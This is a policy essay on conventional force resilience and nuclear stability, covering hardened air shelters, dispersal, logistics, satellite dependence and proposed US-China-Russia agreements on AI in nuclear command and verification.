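A country whose nuclear weapons could survive any attack might still lose a conventional war within days. If missiles wrecked its air force on the ground and hackers cut the power to its ports, its leaders would have few choices left between surrender and nuclear threats. SIPRI notes that a nuclear-armed state that thinks its conventional forces are inferior may be more inclined to use nuclear weapons to avoid losing. *Findings of the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture* (Creedon and Kyl, 2023) says the United States would have to rely more on nuclear weapons if it and its allies could not field enough conventional forces to defeat Russia and China at the same time.

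Fragile conventional forces also give each side a reason to strike first. An attacker gains most by hitting aircraft before they take off, so the side that owns them may want to destroy the sensors and missiles that threaten them before the war has fully begun.

### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial means convincing an adversary that its attack will fail, for example by building concrete shelters to protect aircraft. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to make the adversary suffer for the attack even if it succeeds. Nuclear retaliation is a form of punishment because it does not restore what the victim has already lost.

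Both work on the same sum:

expected gain from attacking = pV − C

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is the value of success to the attacker, and C is the punishment the attacker expects. If V is 100, p is 50 per cent and C is 30, the attacker expects to gain 20. If the defender hardens its bases enough to cut p to 25 per cent, the attacker expects to lose 5.

The defender could get the same result by raising C to 55, but only if the attacker believed the threat. The harm to the attacker from a nuclear strike might be 1,000. If the attacker sees only a 3 per cent chance that the defender would use nuclear weapons over a few air bases, C is still 30. Denial is therefore most useful where a nuclear threat is hard to believe.

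Conventional deterrence is not reliable enough to replace the nuclear threat altogether. Massa and Marine (2025), in *A five-pillar plan to deter strategic attacks*, point out that states have often started wars against stronger forces. They also warn the Pentagon against funding conventional forces by neglecting the nuclear forces that would have to deter escalation.

### Concrete for aircraft

Daryl Press and Keir Lieber have argued that silos are becoming vulnerable. Press has since studied air bases with Nicholas Anderson. *Access Denied?* (Anderson and Press, 2025) models thirty days of air war over Taiwan, in which American aircraft contest the airspace while Chinese missiles strike the bases they fly from. FlightGlobal reports the results for a force of 450 American aircraft.

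| How the United States bases its aircraft | Aircraft lost in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Six main bases | up to 424 |
| 15 bases | 330 |
| 24 bases | 299 |
| Dispersed, with missile defences and jamming of missile guidance | as few as 201 |
| 24 bases, with missile defences and 300 hardened shelters | 52 |

Shelters greatly increase the number of missiles China needs to destroy aircraft on the ground. A missile that scatters bomblets can cover four or five football pitches and destroy several aircraft parked in the open, but destroying one in a shelter takes a single larger warhead and a precise hit. In The International Security Podcast's *Airpower and the Sino-American Contest for Military Primacy in Asia* (2025), Press estimates that with reasonably good jamming around the base, destroying each shelter might take seven or eight missiles. He thinks a good shelter and a good missile cost roughly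 the same, so the cost-exchange ratio strongly favours the defender.

Empty shelters further increase the number of missiles an attacker needs to destroy each aircraft. South Korea has nearly 800 shelters for about 350 modern fighters. An attacker that could not tell which shelters were in use would fire about 17 missiles for each aircraft it destroyed. But South Korea has been reluctant to join a war over Taiwan, so the United States cannot count on those shelters.

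Hardening bases with concrete is also a good defense against better AI surveillance, because it does not depend on hiding. China already knows where the bases are. Software that searches satellite images faster would help China most against aircraft that rely on movement for protection. The US Air Force plans to rely on it under its Agile Combat Employment doctrine, with aircraft moving between airfields every few hours or days. Anderson and Press found that this left losses unchanged or increased them, because it puts aircraft on small airfields where they are easy to destroy.

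Their other objection is that hopping would make a crisis less stable. It works only if China cannot see where the aircraft land. In a crisis over Taiwan, American leaders would therefore feel great pressure to blind Chinese satellites and radars before anyone had fired a shot.

Deptula and Matisek (2026) argue in *Missiles Aren't Strategy* that such models underestimate the defender's ability to adapt. In more than four years of attacks on Ukraine's air bases, Russia has not permanently closed one. American engineers aim to repair about 120 runway craters in six and a half hours, so an attacker has to keep hitting the same runway. This is good evidence that bases can recover, but it is less of an answer to Anderson and Press, whose main worry is the aircraft, because a destroyed F-35 can't be repaired like a runway. Deptula and Matisek also accept that China's missiles and sensors are much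 better than Russia's.

China has taken the danger to its own aircraft more seriously. It built over 400 hardened shelters in a decade, while the United States built 22 in the region, according to a congressional letter reported by The Washington Times (2025). Anderson suspects that American politicians find it hard to persuade voters to support construction jobs in Guam or Japan, and that the armed forces would rather buy aircraft.

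In March 2026, an Iranian missile destroyed an American E-3 radar aircraft parked in the open in Saudi Arabia. Seck, in *Calls for tougher US bunkers, hangars go back years, analysts say*, puts the aircraft's value at up to $500 million. An E-3 is far too big for an ordinary fighter shelter, and so are the tankers that American fighters need to cross the Pacific, so these large aircraft still have to rely on distance, dispersal and missile defence.

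### Parts, munitions and suppliers

Dispersal makes supply harder. Suppose a force's aircraft need an average of 16 of some spare part each week, with breakdowns occurring at random. If all the aircraft are at one base, a stock of 23 gives a better than 95 per cent chance of getting through the week. If they are spread evenly over 16 bases, each base needs three parts to have the same assurance for its own supply, making 48 in all, and these have to be delivered under fire. In *Contested Logistics in the EABO Environment*, German, a Marine supply officer, finds the present supply chain too unresponsive for dispersed forces in the western Pacific.

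Munitions run out even faster. According to Deptula and Matisek, some defenders in the 2026 war with Iran fired up to ten interceptors at a single missile. At that rate, 100 interceptors would stop ten missiles, instead of up to fifty at two per missile. Better tracking software could save interceptors by showing sooner which missiles have already been hit or will land harmlessly.

Several governments are paying for larger munitions stocks. Britain's 2025 defence review promised £1.5 billion for munitions production, including at least six new factories. Japan's defence plan for 2023–27 sets aside about ¥15 trillion of its ¥43 trillion for ammunition, maintenance and stronger facilities. Creedon and Kyl want the United States to buy more long-range conventional missiles than it had planned.

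A new factory adds little resilience if it depends on the enemy for its materials. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare-earth metals and magnets used in missiles and fighters. A second supplier usually costs more in peacetime, and a stockpile ties up money, but either would let production continue after an embargo.

### Missile launchers under Chinese surveillance

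The US Army and Marine Corps have formed units that would take truck-mounted missiles to islands near China and attack ships from there. An older RAND study, *Employing Land-Based Anti-Ship Missiles in the Western Pacific*, described such launchers as mobile and relatively easy to conceal. Wermeling's "Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific" (*Naval War College Review* 79, no. 1, 2026) treats their survival as an open question. It models losses among mobile missile units within reach of Chinese forces and concludes that countering Chinese surveillance may prove crucial to whether these units can deny the sea to an enemy.

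The size of the area China would have to hit supports that emphasis. A bomblet missile covers an area about 200 metres across, or four to five football pitches. If an island has 200 kilometres of roads and tracks, China would need about 1,000 missiles to cover them all. It has roughly 1,800 medium- and intermediate-range missiles for the whole region, so it cannot spare enough to cover the island and has to find the launcher.

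China has been building the satellites to do that. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes two that stay above the same part of the Earth, the radar satellite Ludi Tance-4 and the camera satellite Yaogan-41. Most satellites pass over in minutes, but these can watch continuously. However, the radar can only make out details about 20 metres across or larger, and a typical rocket truck is about seven metres long. The camera is sharper but needs clear skies. These satellites are better suited to following ships, or showing where to point a sharper sensor, than to identifying a truck on their own.

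Unlike a nuclear crew, which can hide until the day it fires, a conventional anti-ship unit has to fire repeatedly, and each launch gives away its position. If a launcher has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed after each launch, it will fire ten times on average. At 5 per cent, it will fire twenty times. Halving the risk is therefore worth as much as doubling the number of launchers, provided there are enough missiles. But a conventional unit can lose half its launchers and still do its job, and China would gain far less by destroying them than it would from a disarming nuclear strike.

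Crews can lower the risk by hiding as nuclear crews do and by moving quickly after firing. Neither measure interferes with China's satellites, so China has little reason to mistake them for the start of a larger attack. Jamming or destroying the satellites might protect more launchers at once, but it brings back the pressure to act early that worries Anderson and Press.

### Satellites, radio links and power

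How much a state would suffer from losing a satellite depends on how resilient its network is and how much its military operations rely on satellites, which Burdette (2025) calls dependence in *The U.S.-China Military Balance in Space*. A navy that finds its targets only by satellite is highly dependent, but it may be safe if the enemy would have to destroy a thousand satellites to stop it. A navy that can also find targets with drones is less dependent and can tolerate a less resilient network.

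Governments can reduce their dependence on satellites by using aircraft, drones and radio relays, and can make satellite networks more resilient by adding satellites or replacing lost ones quickly. In a 2023 test, an American company launched a satellite for the US Space Force 27 hours after receiving the order. This required having a finished satellite and a rocket in storage, so quick replacement depends on stockpiling. In December 2024, the European Union signed a contract for IRIS², a network of about 290 communication satellites, at an expected cost of €10.6 billion. That is about €37 million per satellite, although the price also covers launches, ground equipment and years of operation.

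Large satellite networks are hard to jam, as well as hard to shoot down, because a terminal can switch from one satellite to the next. Chinese researchers simulated an attempt to jam Starlink over Taiwan and found that it could take 1,000 to 2,000 drones, according to the National Security Journal. This was only a simulation, and China could concentrate its jammers around one port or beach. Units also need plans for losing communications. A commander who already has orders for the next two days, or a drone that can recognise its target without a radio link, is much less affected when jamming succeeds.

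Conventional forces also depend on ports, railways and power stations. Massa and Marine cite reports that Chinese hackers have a lasting presence in networks essential to American infrastructure. Backup power is the simplest protection. In 2017 the US Army required its bases to be able to supply their critical missions with energy and water for at least 14 days. A base that relies on generators but stores only two days' worth of fuel would fall short of that requirement.

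Software fixes for equipment such as power station controls often have to wait, because the operator cannot restart the control computers whenever a fix is ready. If an AI model finds 50 flaws a week and engineers can safely fix 20, the number of unfixed flaws grows by 30 a week. The operator does better to have the model rank the flaws and test fixes on a copy of the system, and to keep the most important machines running by hand until they are fixed.

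NATO members agreed in 2025 to spend up to 1.5 per cent of their national income a year by 2035 on this kind of work, including infrastructure, networks, civil preparedness and defence industry. The category is broad enough to include projects that governments had already planned, such as road bridges.

### Should nuclear and conventional forces share equipment?

Using the same systems for nuclear and conventional forces saves money, but separating those systems would make a conventional attack harder to mistake for a nuclear one. The United States has begun to separate them in space. Its current AEHF satellites carry both nuclear orders and battlefield messages, while their planned nuclear successor will leave most battlefield traffic to other systems.

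Some strategists see a benefit in having conventional and nuclear forces share satellites, because an enemy may leave a satellite alone if it knows that the satellite also carries nuclear orders. Whether this makes sharing safer depends on how many attacks it prevents. Suppose an attack on a shared satellite has a 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. If the satellites are separate, suppose the enemy has an 80 per cent chance of attacking the conventional one, and that such an attack has a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. For the nuclear satellite, suppose those chances are 2 per cent and 30 per cent. The total risk with separate satellites is then about 1 per cent, so on these figures sharing is safer only if it keeps the chance of an attack below 10 per cent. That seems optimistic in a war where both sides need satellites to find each other's ships.

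The case for separating nuclear from conventional weapons is weaker, because separation can make the nuclear ones easier to identify. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. If China put its nuclear warheads on a launcher that looked different, an American commander could avoid hitting it by mistake. But an attacker could also train image-recognition software on that difference to identify the nuclear launchers, as it would need to do for a disarming strike. China might reasonably prefer the risk of a mistaken strike to the risk of being easier to disarm.

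This objection hardly applies to large satellites and fixed ground stations, whose positions rivals already know. Separating those first would remove some of the worst misunderstandings without exposing hidden weapons. If a government cannot afford two full systems, a nuclear-only backup would at least keep the loss of the shared system from threatening its ability to retaliate.

### When a stronger defence threatens the other side's deterrent

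China has reason to worry about American conventional forces as well as nuclear ones. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* models an American nuclear strike on Chinese silos and expects no more than two or three missiles to survive, even if China fills its new silo fields. It finds that accurate American cruise missiles could do about as well. Beijing could therefore see the larger stock of long-range missiles that Creedon and Kyl recommend for conventional war as part of a disarming strike. The danger is smaller than the missiles' accuracy suggests, because a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would take more than two hours to reach a silo 2,000 kilometres inland. In that time China might detect the attack and launch its own missiles before they were hit, which would also be dangerous.

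Deptula and Matisek show how a defensive aim can lead to such attacks. They argue that the best way to protect an air base is to destroy the launchers, sensors and command posts behind the missiles aimed at it. After four days of heavy attacks in the 2026 war, Iran's missile and drone launches fell by more than 80 per cent. Deptula and Matisek accept that China could mistake strikes on its dual-capable missiles for an attempt to disarm it. They want careful signalling and choice of targets, but would still plan the strikes.

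Massa and Marine go further towards restraint, suggesting that American war plans might spare China's leaders, national command posts, and nuclear and dual-capable forces. They want defence leaders to insist on such limits when these would meaningfully reduce the risk of nuclear war, even if more American and allied troops die as a result. They also warn that limits on targets cannot remove all of the danger, because a government that is losing a conventional war and expects to fall with it may use nuclear weapons even if no one has attacked its missiles.

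Shelters, spare parts and generators are the least threatening way to strengthen a conventional force, because they can't be used to attack missile silos. They also make restraint easier. An air force that expects to lose 52 aircraft can leave dual-capable launchers alone, while one that expects to lose 424 will want to destroy every launcher it can find. But China would have to take American restraint on trust, because it can count American cruise missiles but can't see secret war plans.

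## Restraint by agreement

A state can make its restraint easier to believe by writing it into an agreement that rivals can verify. Nuclear-armed states have begun to reach agreements on AI, but these mostly concern who decides to use nuclear weapons, not whether the weapons would survive an attack.

Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, made a similar distinction in remarks that CEPA, a US think tank, reported. He said arms control concerns how many weapons states have and where they deploy them, while nuclear risk reduction tries to prevent mistakes and miscalculation. A pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control is risk reduction, and a limit on missile interceptors is arms control.

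### What human control leaves out

A state could keep a promise that people will make every decision about using nuclear weapons and still use AI to help prepare a first strike. It could train software to find a rival's mobile launchers, send drones after the rival's submarines, use an AI model to break into the rival's command network and put thousands of interceptors in orbit. If its president then discussed the results with advisers for a week and ordered a first strike, people would still have made every nuclear decision.

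The pledge therefore does not address a major fear, that AI could threaten second-strike forces. A committee of Britain's upper house warned of this in 2023, a year after Britain promised human control. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI study, cites that warning alongside work from Tsinghua University on Chinese and Russian worries about the tracking of mobile launchers.

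A vulnerable state may also give up more than a secure one by making the pledge, because it has more use for automated retaliation. Its rival does not promise in return to refrain from attacking its leaders.

States have not agreed on what "human control" means either. As Su and colleagues explain, it could mean that a person approves each action, or only that a person supervises a system and can step in. They also have not said which steps before a launch decision it covers. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces called AI "integral" to the command's mission. AI could have that role while the president still makes the final decision.

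### What governments have written and what they have said

The first joint pledge came in July 2022, when Britain, France and the United States submitted a working paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep people in control of actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use. The wording arguably covers early-warning software, but the paper set up no inspections.

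At a 2024 summit on military AI, the same three states and Pakistan endorsed a document with a similar passage. China had until then avoided direct official statements on the subject, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, and Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) describes this as a non-binding agreement that could still build trust. The agreement was narrower than the 2022 pledge because it did not mention the information used to make a decision.

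The written results of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 were about communication. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical American and Chinese sentences announcing a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents. Neither sentence defines an incident. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that China also said the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

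The only written commitment on nuclear risk from the November talks in Shenzhen was a promise by China, Russia and the United States to hold a dialogue on reducing it (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The declaration does not mention AI or set a timetable. Vladimir Putin said it set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

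The broader understanding on military AI rests on a spoken account. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Faisal (2026) quotes him in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

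The May 2026 summit is a reason not to rely on one side's account. The White House said afterward that the two leaders had agreed on Iran and North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither point, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

If Bessent's account is right, the understanding might affect space-based missile defences that have to fire within seconds. A written text would have to settle whether shooting at a missile counts as a "major military action".

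### Limits that would protect a second strike

The table compares proposals that bear more directly on first-strike confidence or on the misunderstandings that could lead to a strike.

| Proposal | What a rival could check | Who would gain most | Who would give up most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks on NC3 | Bombing, but very little hacking | States with few command sites | States that plan to hit command systems in a conventional war |
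| No interference with early-warning satellites | Collisions and close approaches; hacking may look like a fault | States that rely on launch on warning | States with anti-satellite weapons |
| Limits on interceptors | Silos and satellites, fairly well | China, Russia and North Korea | The United States |
| Limits on tracking nuclear forces | Satellites and some ships, but not software | States with mobile launchers or noisy submarines | The United States |
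| Incident channel | Whether anyone answers | Both sides | Neither side gives up much |
| Exchanges on testing and safeguards | Methods, but not which software is in use | Both sides | A state that reveals a weakness |

A ban on attacking nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would need to specify which sites it protects. In May 2025 India fired cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Nur Khan, an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. India could say that it had attacked an ordinary air base. A list of protected sites would make clear whether such a base was covered, but it would also show an enemy which buildings matter. States could start by listing sites that their rivals certainly know about.

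Hacking is harder to cover in an agreement, because spying can look like preparation for an attack. A promise to stay out of nuclear networks altogether would be clearer, since any intrusion would break it. The victim would still have to work out who was responsible, and both sides would have to give up valuable intelligence, including any locations of mobile launchers they could get by hacking.

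Early-warning satellites are easier to protect by agreement. They are few, and other states know their orbits. If a rule required foreign satellites to stay a set distance away, states could check compliance with telescopes and radar. There is also a precedent in a 1971 agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war. China is not a party to it. The main objection is that some of these satellites also help to shoot down conventional missiles, so an enemy would have to spare a satellite even if it was helping the other side win the battle.

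Interceptors can be counted, as the 1972 treaty on missile defence showed. It eventually allowed each superpower 100 interceptors at one site and banned space-based ones. Gulf Today reports that Russia and China jointly said in May 2026 that Trump's planned missile shield threatened strategic stability. Both would therefore probably welcome new limits.

A limit on orbiting interceptors could not easily allow a defense against North Korea without also allowing some defense against China. By the FPRI formula, the 5,600 or so interceptors needed to stop four fast-burning North Korean missiles could also stop about 20 of the slower-burning missiles in China's silo field at Hami. Short-range interceptors based near North Korea would suit both the United States and China better, because they could not reach missiles rising from western China.

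Limits on tracking would protect hidden weapons most directly, but they would be very hard to enforce. A state could count its rival's radar satellites, but these also watch ships, crops and tanks, and private companies own many of them. Two navies could promise not to follow each other's missile submarines. But a navy that complained of being followed would reveal how good its sonar was, and one that heard nothing would not know whether its rival was keeping the promise.

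### Why software is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. The paper finds no equivalent measurement for AI, because researchers can partly work out how a neural network reaches its answers, but not well enough to satisfy experts on both sides of a treaty.

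Counting AI models would not help verify an agreement, because an engineer needs only minutes to copy a model that recognises missile launchers, and one hidden copy is as useful as the original. To test such a model, inspectors from the country with the launchers would have to show it pictures of their country's camouflage, which would give the model's owner examples it lacked. The owner could also retrain the model after the inspectors left. A digital fingerprint can prove that a file has not changed, but only to someone with access to the military computer that runs it.

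States can verify limits on equipment such as satellites and interceptors much better than limits on software, although improvements in software are more likely to surprise a rival.

### Channels and exchanges

Measures that build confidence through openness need less verification, and Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for anything stricter. Participants at a Washington meeting in February 2026 also doubted that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion and lists options including incident reporting and a special testing regime for AI in nuclear systems.

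An incident channel would be useful if, for example, an AI agent run by an American company broke into a Chinese military network by mistake. Suppose Chinese officials think the intrusion has a 30 per cent chance of being the start of an attack. An innocent American government would send a reassuring message 90 per cent of the time, but an attacker might send the same message 60 per cent of the time. The message should therefore lower the officials' estimate to only 22 per cent.

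If the message came with the agent's access codes and instructions for removing it, an attacker would be much less willing to send it. If an innocent government would include these 60 per cent of the time and an attacker 5 per cent, the estimated probability that the sender is an attacker should fall to about 3 per cent. It would help if the two governments agreed in advance on what a report must contain.

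Exchanges on testing between the United States and China could make both countries safer, because a false alarm in China's warning system would endanger Americans too. The two governments could compare their methods for checking that two sensors are independent, without disclosing which tests their systems had failed. Neither could be sure that the other was using the software it had described, but the exchange could still help because each state has its own reasons to adopt a good test.

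### Why a leading state might agree

In November 2026 Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). These positions match the two countries' interests. The United States is ahead in AI and missile defence, so it would give up more under most limits. A Chinese proposal for restraint may be sincere, but restraint would also give China time to catch up.

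The leading state may still gain from restraint, because it too would suffer in an accidental war. Suppose it faces a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war over a decade and would lose 100 units in that war, giving an expected loss of 2. Better counterforce weapons might cut the damage to 60 and the expected loss to 1.2. But if they frightened its rival into launching on warning, they would add a risk of mistaken launch, in which the leading state would suffer the full 100. If that added risk exceeded 0.8 percentage points, the leading state would be better off without the weapons.

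This gives the leading state a strong reason to accept incident channels and better warning, which lower the risk of accidents without limiting its weapons. It has a reason to accept limits on the weapons themselves only if those weapons make the rival more likely to fire by mistake. Leaders have no such reason if they believe their rival will launch on warning regardless of what they do.

Because a lead may not last, the leading state has another reason to negotiate while it still has something to trade. It could offer limits on interceptors in return for limits on China's new missiles. Petrovics (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, a US think tank that favours military restraint, adds that unchecked competition could lead more countries to build nuclear weapons and weaken the large powers' current dominance.

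### Are AI agreements easier than arms control?

Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in November 2026 that agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than agreements on either subject alone. It doubts that Cold War-style arms control can work among three large nuclear powers with unresolved disputes. Concern about AI has created interest in cooperation, which could help nuclear diplomacy. Governments have also found it fairly easy to say they reject letting an algorithm launch missiles, though they have not formally renounced it.

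The centre also answers two common objections. The first is that AI changes too fast for diplomats, but the centre replies that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would stay relevant for years. The second is that private companies develop most AI. The centre replies that this can help, because the companies' standards and testing practices are partly public, and a treaty can refer to them more easily than to a secret weapons programme.

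The argument that militaries absorb new technology slowly is sound for new weapons and doctrine, but weaker for software that analysts can install on computers they already use. The agreements that look easiest to reach do not limit counterforce weapons, so reaching them would not show that governments were ready to limit threats to second-strike forces.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) goes further, calling the principle of human control necessary but insufficient. It urges the major nuclear-armed states to make the principle a formal, ideally binding, commitment. It also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI in command systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. A rival could not see whether a firebreak was switched on, but a state would benefit from its own firebreaks even if its rival had none.

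The association also wants states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the only purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Giving up prompt retaliation would do more than any human-control pledge to prevent a war caused by a false alarm. But a government is unlikely to give it up while it believes that its missiles would not survive if it waited. It would first need better-protected forces or credible limits on the weapons that threaten them.
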